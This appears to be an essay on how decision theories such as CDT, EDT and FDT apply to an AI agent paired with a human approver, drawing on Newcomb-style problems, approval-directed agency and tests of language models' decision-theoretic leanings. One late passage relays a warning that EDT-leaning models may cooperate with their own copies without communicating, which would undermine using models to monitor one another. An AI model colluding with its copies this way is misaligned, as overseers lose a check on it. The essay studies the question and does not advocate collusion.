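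*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the five-and-ten problem to show how badly this can go wrong. A program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is money. It has access to its own code and the code of its world, which pays it the value of the bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

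Given enough time to search, this program takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the program found a proof of P, it would take the $5, which would make the first half of P true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows. So a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. The program therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5, even though P's prediction about the $10 is true only because the program doesn't take it.

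A little uncertainty often doesn't help. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines being damaged, so it goes left. An AI could make a similar mistake about its manager. If she has signed every draft for a year, the AI may believe that she would refuse one only if she had discovered fraud. Whenever it supposes a refusal, it also imagines an investigation, so it will concede far too much to avoid being refused.

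The company could collect evidence by having the manager refuse one draft in fifty at random. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that an unpredictable act can have different effects from the same act done as a rule. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer might overlook a theft that would happen only as a random anomaly, but wouldn't hire an agent that steals routinely. Similarly, a supplier might tolerate one random refusal but avoid a manufacturer that refuses as a rule.

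### This function, or whichever function the chooser runs

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that FDT needs impossible suppositions less often than its defenders think. Kocurek favours CDT but accepts FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. "If my algorithm had output two boxes" has two readings. Read de re, "my algorithm" names the function the chooser actually runs, and the supposition is impossible. Read de dicto, it means whichever function the chooser would have been running. She might have run a different one, so the supposition is possible.

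The two readings coincide only if the chooser is certain that she would still be running the same function if its output had been different. Kocurek calls this assumption Counterfactual Robustness. Few people could be certain of this, because few know which function they run, but an AI that can read its own source code might be.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar solution, in which the chooser asks what would happen if she used another decision function. They decided that it doesn't help, because the predictor predicts the function she actually uses, and she would still have to work out what the predictor would have said if that function had behaved differently. The de dicto reading seems to avoid this problem when the predictor examines the chooser, since if she had used another function, the predictor would have examined that one. It works less well for two identical programs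 that people wrote independently, because supposing that one were different gives no reason to suppose that the other would be too. Copies of a commercial AI are an easier case, because if the vendor had shipped a different version, every customer would have received it.

An AI and its manager may need both readings at once. If the AI knows its code, "if the AI had proposed something else" supposes something impossible about a fixed function. The manager doesn't know her rule H, so "if she had refused" is an ordinary supposition about a person who might have decided differently. "If C had been different" could be either kind of supposition.

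Kocurek thinks that probability theory can handle even the impossible suppositions. Schwarz had worried that they could break the laws of probability, since someone who supposes a contradiction gives both a claim and its negation a probability of 1, when the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the chooser's "not" needn't mean the same as the theorist's. The chooser can accept both a claim and what she calls its negation, while the theorist, who uses "not" in the standard way, describes her beliefs with ordinary probabilities. On this approach, to suppose something impossible is to temporarily reinterpret the words that state it. Kocurek admits that the theory is incomplete, because it leaves context to determine which reinterpretations are reasonable.

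The online post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes a view on which a wide range of suppositions can be valid, subject to a few coherence constraints like those on probabilities, and there is no correct procedure to find. For a composite, one such constraint would surely be that C(x) still equals H(x, A(x)). Supposing a different joint output would then require supposing a different A, a different H, or both.

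### A change in the AI, the manager or both

It matters which of these a person has in mind. *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals* (Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion, 2018) reports an experiment about a hallway light with a switch at each end. The light is on when the switches are in the same position, and both are currently up. Of the people who read "If switch A or switch B was down, the light would be off", 69% judged it true. Only 22% did when the condition was that the two switches "were not both up", although the two conditions are logically equivalent. Ciardelli and colleagues conclude that the first wording leads people to consider flipping one switch at a time, while the second also leads them to consider flipping both, which would leave the light on.

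A pair facing Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the manager can reverse whatever the AI proposes. Suppose the AI proposes one box and she approves. The pair would have taken two boxes if the AI had proposed two or if she had reversed its proposal, but still one box if both had happened.

Researchers who study causation run into this problem when they combine many small variables into one large one. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example with two pairs of variables, in which X₁ influences Y₁ but Y₂ influences X₂. The effect of the average of the Xs on the average of the Ys is ambiguous, because raising the X average through X₁ changes the Y average, but raising it through X₂ doesn't.

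*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) proves exactly when such a question has an answer, for systems in which effects are proportional to causes. Suppose a zone has two units of equal weight, and raising the cause by 1 raises the effect by 1 in unit 1 and by 3 in unit 2. The result of lowering the zone's average cause by 1 then depends on how it is lowered. Lowering both units by 1 reduces the average effect by 2, lowering only unit 1 by 2 reduces it by 1, and lowering only unit 2 by 2 reduces it by 3. If any change to the units is allowed, changing the average cause has a definite effect only when all the units respond equally. If every unit must shift by the same amount, the effect is always definite. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) sets a similar condition for merging variables, which must "work the same way" under the allowed changes.

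The same lesson applies to the joint output, although it is a choice rather than an average. "If C had been different" has a definite consequence only if every permitted way of changing C leads to the same result, or if someone narrows down the permitted ways. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026) narrow them by ability. On their account, an agent could have done otherwise only if it could have carried out the necessary steps with the observations and resources it had. A manager who may only sign or refuse therefore could not have turned a two-box proposal into one-boxing.

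### The composite as a graph

A mechanised causal graph separates these routes. An ordinary causal graph has a variable for each event, with arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a variable for each event's mechanism, which determines how the event responds to its causes. A decision's mechanism is the decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues use these graphs to distinguish decision theories by the variable the chooser changes, which is the act for CDT and the rule for FDT.

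Their graphs contain only one decision, but *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) allows several, and adds arrows from other mechanisms into decision rules. An arrow from the manager's rule to the AI's, for example, means that the AI's rule would have been different if hers had been. Whether to draw such an arrow depends on assumptions about how agents pick their rules, as *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) explains. A graph for the AI and its manager in Newcomb's problem might look like this:

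| Variable | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|
| The AI's rule, A | H, if the AI adapts to the manager |
| The manager's rule, H | A, if she adapts to the AI |
| The proposal | A |
| The joint output | H and the proposal |
| The opaque box | A alone, or both A and H |
| The payoff | The joint output and the box |

The graph has two decision rules but no single variable for the function C, which combines A and H. The joint output is an event that comes after both rules. Changing only that event does not change what is in the box, because the predictor looked at the rules. Under CDT, this is the change to suppose, and it favours taking both boxes. FDT requires supposing a change in a rule instead, and here either of two rules could be changed.

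The arrows between the rules can cost a player money. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The AI can simulate the human perfectly. The human has heard that it is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9 and trusts it to adapt. It foresees the 9 and writes 1. Because the arrow runs from her rule to the AI's, she earns $9 and the AI earns only $1, even though it is the better predictor.

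### A split Newcomb problem

The AI now proposes taking one box or two. The manager always approves a two-box proposal, but changes a one-box proposal to two-boxing with probability r. The boxes and the 99% accuracy are as before.

Suppose first that the predictor models the final act. If the AI proposes one box, the expected payoff is

(1 − r) × $990,000 + r × $11,000,

compared with $11,000 if it proposes two. With r = 0.3, proposing one box is worth $696,300. The AI should propose one box unless the manager is certain to override it. This predictor has to foresee each override, however. If she knew only that overrides happen 30% of the time, the best she could do after a one-box proposal would be to predict one-boxing every time, and she would be right in only 70% of cases.

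If the predictor models only the AI, a one-box proposal fills the opaque box with probability 0.99 whatever the manager does. An override then adds the $1,000 from the transparent box, so the proposal is worth

(1 − r) × $990,000 + r × $991,000 = $990,000 + r × $1,000.

If the override is certain, the pair expects $991,000, $1,000 more than from plain one-boxing. A two-box proposal is still worth only $11,000.

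The full set of routes to each joint output includes one that this manager never takes, in which she reverses a two-box proposal:

| AI proposes | Manager | Joint output | Value if the predictor models the final act | Value if the predictor models only the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Approves | One box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One box | Reverses | Two boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 |
| Two boxes | Approves | Two boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |
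| Two boxes | Reverses | One box | $990,000 | $10,000 |

When the predictor models the final act, it makes no difference which rule changed to produce a different joint output. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so FDT can advise the pair just as it would advise a single chooser. This case best supports the view that the composite is one decision-maker. If the predictor models only the AI, however, two-boxing is worth either $991,000 or $11,000 depending on which rule changed, so "if C had been two boxes" has no definite value until that rule is specified.

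In this version the box's contents don't depend on the manager's rule, so if she followed FDT she would reverse the proposal, as a causal theorist would, and the extra $1,000 isn't a flaw in FDT. But she should check whether the AI adapts to her. Suppose its makers trained it on rewards that fall whenever she rejects a proposal. If her rule is to reverse one-box proposals, it will learn to propose two boxes, and a predictor who models the AI will leave the opaque box empty. Her attempt to gain $1,000 would cost the pair $979,000.

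One might average over the routes instead of choosing between them. Lassiter proposes this for everyday speech in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*. Einstein said that if he weren't a physicist he would probably be a musician, though he could have had any other profession. Lassiter weights each way of making a condition true by how probable it is, given what the speaker knows about causes. Suppose a firing squad has two riflemen, whose rifles each independently fail 1% of the time. "If they hadn't both fired" includes the case where neither fires, but that case gets only about 0.5% of the weight. In the other cases one rifle still fires, so it is reasonable to say that the prisoner would still have died.

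Suppose the AI proposes two boxes 2% of the time and the manager reverses 5% of its one-box proposals. The pair then takes two boxes in 6.9% of cases, of which 29% are due to the AI and 71% to the manager. If the predictor models only the AI, the expected payoff supposing "C had been two boxes" is about 0.29 × $11,000 + 0.71 × $991,000, or roughly $707,000. This is less than the $990,000 expected from one box, so the pair should take one box.

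This gives an answer, but the advice depends on which member makes mistakes more often. If the AI's share of the weight fell below about 0.1%, the same calculation would favour taking both boxes, even though the boxes and the predictor were unchanged. Lassiter meant the method to explain what people mean by such sentences, and it may well do that. But using it to make choices resembles the reasoning of the agent that kept left because it associated the right-hand path with cosmic rays.

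### Two composites with the same AI

Two competing manufacturers use the same AI, each with its own manager, and face the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as the prisoner and her twin. The two copies of the AI see the same situation and make the same proposal. Each manager independently approves a proposal to cooperate with probability 0.8, and otherwise defects. Both managers always approve a proposal to defect.

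If the AI proposes cooperation, each company can expect the following:

| This manager | Other manager | Probability | Payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | 0.64 | $1,000,000 | $640,000 |
| Approves | Rejects | 0.16 | $0 | $0 |
| Rejects | Approves | 0.16 | $1,001,000 | $160,160 |
| Rejects | Rejects | 0.04 | $1,000 | $40 |

The total for each side is $800,200 if the AI proposes cooperation, compared with $1,000 if it proposes defection. An AI that follows FDT treats its two copies as one function, so it proposes cooperation.

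The managers still face the dilemma that the shared AI has solved for itself. Each company gets $1,000,000 if the other cooperates, plus $1,000 if it itself defects. Once the AI has proposed cooperation, a manager who is sure to approve expects $800,000, and one who is sure to reject expects $801,000. Each gains $1,000 by rejecting, whatever the other does, but if both reject, each company gets only $1,000.

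Defecting would therefore have been worth $1,000 to this company if the AI's function had been different, and $801,000 if only the manager's response had been. A third possibility is that one copy of the AI malfunctioned. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish a physical change, which affects what the code does on one machine, from a logical change, which affects what it does everywhere. If a physical change in this company's copy had led to the defection, defecting would also have been worth $801,000, since the other company would still have received a proposal to cooperate.

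Soares and Fallenstein discuss a similar case with a single agent, whose opponent copies its move 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of 1.6, and defecting 1.4. They would represent the case with a graph in which the opponent's move depends on the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness, but they add that building such a graph is harder than finding exact copies of an algorithm. The two companies are harder still to represent, because a manager who makes her own choice replaces the source of randomness.

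The managers also may not be independent. The unnamed reader in the MIRI exchange suggests modelling similar agents as acting randomly, with their acts drawn from distributions that share some parameters. Two managers who took the same training course might fit this description. Their answers on a given day could be independent even though both follow the same rule, which is to approve with probability a. If that rule had been different, it would have been different in both companies, and each would expect $1,000 + a × $999,000. A manager who follows FDT and believes she shares her rule with the other should always approve.

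She doesn't need to be sure of this. Approving costs her company $1,000, and the other company's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to it. So she should approve if deciding to approve would raise the chance that the other manager approves by more than 0.1 percentage points, in whatever sense of "would" her decision theory uses. It will be very hard to establish whether a link this weak exists.

Measuring similarity would help only if everyone knew what the measure covered. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that agents who see a single number for how similar they are can reach the same cooperative outcomes as agents who can read each other's code. But the two companies could report very different numbers depending on whether they compared their AIs, which are identical, or their joint outputs, which match only 68% of the time when the AI proposes cooperation. No one could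 tell from a score of 68% that the AIs always agree and the managers decide separately.

Language models interpret such numbers in different ways. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the experimenters told models in a one-shot dilemma that the other player's decision-making was 60% similar to theirs. In one response, a model treated this as a 60% chance that the other player would reach the same conclusion, and cooperated. In another, a model reasoned that a similar player would also see defection as the dominant strategy, and defected.

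### What FDT needs to know about the pair

Before FDT can advise the composite, someone has to answer four questions:

- Which rule is open to change: the AI's, the manager's or both?
- What else depends on each rule? The predictor may model the AI, the manager or both, and other companies may run the same AI or train their managers in the same way.
- Would either rule adapt to a change in the other? An AI that learns to avoid rejections makes the manager's rule far more important than it looks.
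- What can the manager do after saying no? If she can't substitute her own choice, some of the routes to a given joint output don't exist.

Observation can help with the second question. If the opaque box tends to be full for companies with one version of the AI, regardless of who the manager is, the predictor is probably modelling the AI. Updateless EDT also requires only such frequencies. Under it, the chooser picks the rule that would be the best news, without first updating on what she has observed. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only in cases that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. Still, frequencies can mislead an analyst who wants to know what would happen if one rule changed. For example, careful companies may both buy a better AI and hire better managers, so the analyst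 could credit one with the effects of the other.

A company that can set both the AI's rule and the manager's rule avoids the ambiguity in the split Newcomb problem. It can compare the four rows of the table, each of which has a definite value for a given predictor. If the predictor models only the AI, the company should have the AI propose one box and the manager reverse it. If the predictor models the final act, no option is better than having the AI propose one box and the manager approve it.

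In the dilemma between the two manufacturers, setting both rules isn't enough. A company that treats the other's manager as independent will have its AI propose cooperation and its own manager reject the proposal, for an expected $801,000. If the other company reasons the same way, each gets $1,000. To decide whether to tell its manager to approve, a company must ask what the other company would have told its manager if the first had given different instructions.

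## Whose decision theory shows in the composite's choices

Few companies can set the decision rules of both the AI and its human approver. Most buy an AI that another firm has trained and give it to a manager who already has her own way of choosing, so the two may follow different decision theories. Someone who studies only their joint outputs might find that they fit the AI's theory, the manager's, or no consistent theory.

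*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) gives the closest formal treatment of this situation. An approval-directed agent, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in 2014, tries only to get the highest possible score from an overseer. Oesterheld's overseer scores each act by the utility she expects from it, so the model involves two decision theories. The overseer uses hers to compute the score, and the agent uses its own to find the act that will score highest. Oesterheld also intends the model to represent reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In that case, the formula for the reward takes the overseer's place.

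### An agent that works for a score

The agent picks an act a. The overseer sees the act and makes an observation o of the world, and she may have private information e about how to score. Oesterheld assumes that she also knows everything the agent knows. Let U be the utility of what happens, by the standards of the system's designer. An overseer who follows EDT awards the score

r = E(U | a, o, e),

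which is the utility she expects now that she has learned of the act. An overseer who follows CDT awards

r = E(U | do(a), o, e).

Here the approver treats the act as if someone had set it from outside, so she doesn't take it as evidence about its causes. The agent compares acts by the score R it expects from each, using E(R | a) if it follows EDT and E(R | do(a)) if it follows CDT.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time and the overseer can't see the money. Under EDT, she scores taking one box at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and taking both at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Under CDT, the chance that the opaque box is full is the same for both acts, so she scores taking both $1,000 higher whatever that chance is. If she puts it at 50%, for example, she scores taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000.

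Oesterheld notes that this gives a causal overseer a reason to misreport her estimates. Once the agent has taken both boxes, she agrees that it probably got only $1,000, and she estimates its expected payoff at $101,000. But if she awards her honest estimates, taking one box will score higher and the agent will do that, which she considers a mistake. To get it to take both boxes, she has to award $501,000 for an outcome she expects to be worth $101,000.

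### What the overseer sees before she scores

Suppose the overseer sees the agent's winnings before she assigns a score. She awards whatever amount she sees, regardless of which decision theory she follows. The agent therefore faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, and takes one box if it follows EDT or two if it follows CDT.

In another case, the money goes straight to a purpose the overseer values and nobody shows it to her, so she can score the agent only on its act. If she follows EDT, even a causal agent takes one box. It still believes that it can't change what is in the opaque box, but its act causes its score, and she scores taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. If the overseer is causal, even an agent that follows EDT takes both boxes, because she always scores that $1,000 higher.

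With two theories for each party and two things to score by, there are eight cases:

| Agent follows | Overseer follows | Choice if she scores by the money | Choice if she scores by the act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | EDT | One box | One box |
| EDT | CDT | One box | Two boxes |
| CDT | EDT | Two boxes | One box |
| CDT | CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes |

The proof for the third column starts from the condition that the observation tells the overseer so much that the act adds nothing:

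E(U | a, o, e) = E(U | do(a), o, e) = E(U | o, e).

Both kinds of overseer therefore award the same score. The agent doesn't yet know o or e, so it averages over them. By the law of total expectation, a person's current estimate equals the expected value of her later estimates. An agent that follows EDT therefore maximizes E(U | a), as it would without an overseer. The same law holds for probabilities under do(a), so an agent that follows causal decision theory maximizes E(U | do(a)).

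For the last column, the condition is that the observation adds nothing once the overseer knows the act. If both parties follow EDT, the law of total expectation again gives E(U | a). If the agent follows EDT and the overseer CDT, the agent's expected score is

E(R | a) = Σ_e P(e | a) E(U | do(a), e).

The overseer's private information doesn't depend on the act, so P(e | a) equals P(e | do(a)). The sum is therefore E(U | do(a)), which a follower of CDT maximizes. The act influences the score directly and the two have no common cause, so E(R | do(a)) = E(R | a). A causal agent therefore chooses as an evidential one would, and the overseer's theory determines that choice.

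Oesterheld proves only these two extremes, but a simple mixture of them is easy to work out. Suppose the overseer sees the money before scoring with probability s, and otherwise scores by the act. For a causal agent under an EDT overseer, taking one box gains $799,000 in score if she doesn't see the money and loses $1,000 if she does, so the agent takes one box unless s is above 99.875%. For an EDT agent under a causal overseer, taking one box loses $1,000 if she doesn't see the money and gains $799,000 if she does, so the agent takes one box whenever s is above 0.125%. With these payoffs, having EDT in either role is enough for one-boxing for nearly all values of s, because the gain from one-boxing under EDT is far larger than the loss under CDT.

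Developers who train an AI on feedback and want to leave questions of decision theory to the overseer must have her score each act before she learns its outcome. Christiano considers this essential to approval-directed agency. Oesterheld notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer looks at both the act and the world, he recommends giving her and the agent the same decision theory. For example, if a manufacturer trains its purchasing AI on the rating a manager gives each draft the day she reads it, the AI will act on her theory, whereas an AI trained on the year-end accounts will act on its own.

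### Where the model stops

The theorem covers only CDT and EDT, and only a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. It is hard to extend to theories that don't compute some form of expected utility, because the law of total expectation wouldn't apply.

Oesterheld also leaves out logical dependence, such as the link between two copies of one AI, because standard causal graphs can't represent it. He suggests adding a variable for the shared algorithm's output and treating it as a common cause of what the copies do, which is close to how FDT treats the copies. His results apply directly to these graphs. He expects the results to hold under other fixes to the graphs too, but showing this would take new proofs.

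Two more of the model's assumptions don't fit the purchasing pair well. One is that the approver knows everything the agent knows, but the manager hasn't read the supplier's messages. The other is that the agent's only goal is a high score, but a real AI may have acquired other goals in training.

### From a score to a veto

A manager approves a contract before it takes effect, so she judges the act alone. Her theory prevails in the last column of the table, but it may not here, because a yes or a no gives her less control than a score does. Suppose she accepts a proposal only if she scores it above the default, and she and the AI both want only to make the most money. The predictor is right 90% of the time about the pair's final act, which avoids the complications of the split Newcomb problem.

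| If she refuses, the pair gets | Both follow EDT | AI follows EDT, approver CDT | AI follows CDT, approver EDT | Both follow CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One box | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Two boxes | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| One box | One box | One box | One box | Two boxes |

If a refusal leaves the pair with nothing, the human approves whatever the AI proposes, so the pair's choice follows the AI's theory. Taking one box and taking both are each better than nothing under either theory, as long as a causal approver thinks the opaque box might be full. If the default is instead to take one box or to take both, a pair with different theories always ends up with the default, because both must agree to depart from it.

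Training can give the approver back some of her power if the AI's makers reward it for every proposal she accepts. If the default is two boxes and she follows EDT, one box is the only proposal she will accept, so even an AI that follows CDT proposes it. The same training has no effect when the default is nothing, because she would accept either proposal. The approver can also ask for both options at once and pick the one she scores higher. Her theory then determines the choice, whatever the default is.

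The result also depends on whether the approver can look into the opaque box before she answers. In Oesterheld's model, an overseer who sees the money leaves an EDT agent free to take one box. But an approver with a veto compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 if she sees a full box, and $0 with $1,000 if she sees an empty one. If the default is to take both boxes, she refuses a one-box proposal in either case, whether she follows EDT or CDT. The predictor expects this and usually leaves the box empty, so the pair's expected payoff is only $101,000. Seeing the contents therefore lowers the pair's expected payoff when she has a veto, even though it would make her scores more accurate if she were only scoring the agent.

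### How people choose when an AI predicts them

A real approver's decision theory isn't known in advance. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested how 1,305 people choose in four studies built on Newcomb's problem, with an AI as the predictor. The basic task followed the usual rules, with $1 in Box A and either $3 or nothing in Box B. The experimenters didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, and it made no real predictions.

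In the first study, half of the 200 participants saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor, and the other half saw a picker wheel that was supposed to fill Box B at random. Of those who faced the AI, 41% took only Box B, compared with 26% of those who faced the wheel. Neither CDT nor EDT gives a reason to leave $1 behind when a wheel has filled the box, so those 26% were probably confused or careless. The AI's effect is the difference of 15 percentage points. The experimenters had set the AI to predict one-boxing every time, so people who took both boxes got $4 and the others got $3.

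The second study, with 601 people, gave a clearer result. When the predictor was a random generator, 15.3% took one box, compared with 45.0% when it was an AI. Some participants first talked with a chatbot, which asked about a recent purchase and their attitude to risk, and was instructed to end by claiming to know what they would do next. 42.0% of them took one box, so the conversation made no detectable difference.

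The one-boxers' beliefs don't quite support calling them followers of EDT. With $1 and $3 at stake, EDT favours taking one box only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. The participants who faced an AI put its accuracy at 62% to 63% on average, with about the same estimates from one-boxers and two-boxers. At 62%, the expected value is $1.86 for one box and $2.14 for two. Some one-boxers also wrote that they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI expected, which isn't evidential reasoning. Naito and Shirado found that a model mixing causal and evidential reasoning fitted the choices best, though only slightly better than a purely evidential one.

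The third study replaced the boxes with everyday situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to hire the participant, and it makes offers only to people it predicted would not interview elsewhere. The participant then gets an interview invitation from another company. Across three such stories, people gave up the extra option in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had. The effect was therefore not specific to AI predictors.

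In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds, with feedback after each. When the AI predicted two boxes every time, the share of one-boxers fell, but 30.6% still took one box in the last round. The AI's apparent accuracy rose as people adapted to its fixed prediction.

None of these people was approving an AI's proposal, so the studies are only indirect evidence of how a manager would behave. Most participants took both boxes under every condition, including when they faced an AI. A manager facing Newcomb's original stakes might be more willing to take one box, since at those stakes EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. She might also behave like the participants if she knows that the AI forecasts her answers before drafting anything.

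### How language models choose

Language models lean more heavily towards one box. The main test is DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that Oesterheld and others first released in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, it has 407 capability questions with correct answers and 130 attitude questions without them. One capability question, reproduced in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, asks whether Alice should buy a sleep mask before she faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An attitude question might ask whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma.

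In the 2024 work, models that reasoned better about decision theory also agreed more with EDT. The capability half of the test is now nearly too easy. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of those questions correctly, where random guessing would get 40%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, confirms the link between capability and EDT in newer models and reports that a given model agrees with EDT more when it thinks for longer.

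EDT may be the wrong name for this tendency. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. One of these cases concerned a blackmail letter from a perfect predictor. Paying costs $100 million but would be good news, because someone who pays receives the letter only when no scandal is coming. A scandal would cost $150 million, but paying does nothing to prevent one. EDT recommends paying, but Mythos 5 refused. It also recognized the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and recalled the answer they defend, so it may have been repeating what it had read.

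Other evidence points the same way but has similar weaknesses. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, found that the major models took one box in Newcomb's problem and smoked in the lesion case, the combination Yudkowsky and Soares wanted from FDT. But many defenders of EDT argue that it also permits smoking in realistic versions of the case. Members of the DTBench team make this point in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Claude model, and say that EDT and FDT agree on nearly every question in the set. They looked at 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of these, so a preference for FDT can't explain most of the model's departures from EDT.

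The models' answers are much less ambiguous when they are asked directly which theory is correct. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. But an AI that endorses FDT in conversation may not follow it when negotiating for steel.

### What training does to an AI's theory

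That experiment mainly tested whether training could change a model's views. The experimenters had Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Both players got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other lost 1. The experimenters sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

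Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperating answer meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages −1/15 points. Each defecting answer meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and averages 16/15. Training therefore strengthens defection, even though every answer would get 1 point if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. The procedure rewards whatever does best against a fixed set of opponents, which is how a causal theorist thinks about the game.

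After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say CDT is the correct theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way, so the change spread from the games to abstract philosophy. Real training is unlikely to contain such pure examples, and the experimenters say the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker elsewhere. They also acknowledge that developers could easily override it by training a model towards the theory the developers prefer.

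A related pressure applies to simpler learning programs, many of which estimate the value of each act and then choose the best one. Such a program can settle on a policy only if every act it takes is the best available given that policy. In a Newcomb problem where the predictor responds to the program's policy, always taking both boxes meets this condition, but always taking one box does not, because the opaque box would nearly always be full and an occasional experiment with both boxes would pay $1,000 more. In some other problems, the program never settles on any policy, although at least one would meet the condition.

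Anthropic mentions the argument that reinforcement learning favours CDT because it selects acts that cause high reward. This fits the part of Oesterheld's theorem that covers an overseer who sees the outcome. In that case the composite's choices follow the agent's decision theory, and reinforcement learning may make that theory causal. The argument fits less well with the leading models' descriptions of themselves, so something else in their training must favour FDT, perhaps the many essays that defend it.

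### When the AI and the approver differ

If these findings carry over to real work, a typical composite has an AI that leans towards taking one box and an approver who is somewhat more likely to take two boxes than one. If two boxes are the default and approvers choose as the participants in the second study did, they will accept fewer than half of the AI's one-box proposals. A predictor would have to know the individual approver to forecast the pair's choice well.

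If the agent and its approver share a decision theory, the pair makes the same choice in every row of both tables, as long as the approver can't look into the opaque box. An observer can then attribute that theory to the composite without knowing how approval works. If their theories differ and the approver has a veto, the pair takes whichever number of boxes is the default. Neither CDT nor EDT describes that behaviour, although each member follows its own theory perfectly.

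A difference between the agent's and the approver's decision theories may still be useful. Anthropic warns that models inclined towards EDT may cooperate with their own copies without communicating, which could make it harder to use such models to monitor one another. An approver who isn't a copy of the AI and reasons differently is less likely to cooperate with it for that reason.

When the AI and its approver follow different decision theories, whoever sets the default has a great deal of power over the outcome. Suppose the purchasing AI follows FDT, the manager follows CDT, and the steel supplier is again predicting whether the manufacturer will pay the $50,000 premium. If payment needs the manager's approval, she'll refuse once the steel has arrived. The supplier foresees this, and the deal is worth $10,000 on average. The company could instead have its bank pay automatically unless the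 AI proposes to cancel and the manager agrees. The AI never proposes to cancel, so the supplier can expect payment, and the deal is worth $940,500.

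## Whether two members with different beliefs and values can have one set of preferences

The AI and the manager could disagree about Newcomb's problem even when both wanted the most money and agreed on the predictor's accuracy. In a real purchasing department, they may also disagree about what is likely and what is worth having. Even if both follow the same decision theory, someone must combine their beliefs and values into one set before applying it to C, because CDT, EDT and FDT each require a single probability distribution and a single measure of value.

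### Members who share their beliefs

If only the values differ, there is a well-known answer. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group whose members all assign the same probabilities and rank options by expected utility. Suppose the group also ranks options by expected utility, using those same probabilities, and satisfies the Pareto condition, so that it prefers an option whenever every member does. Harsanyi proved that its utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. For a pair,

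U(c) = w₁U₁(c) + w₂U₂(c),

where c is an outcome and the weights are fixed and not negative. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, put the result in terms of a machine that acts for two people. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. When the two share their beliefs, a Pareto optimal policy is one that maximizes such a sum.

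The proof is mostly geometry. Each policy is a point on a graph, with the AI's expected utility on one axis and the manager's on the other. A coin toss between two policies gives a point on the line between them, so the points fill a shape with no dents. Through any point on the shape's upper right edge, one can draw a straight line that has the whole shape on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

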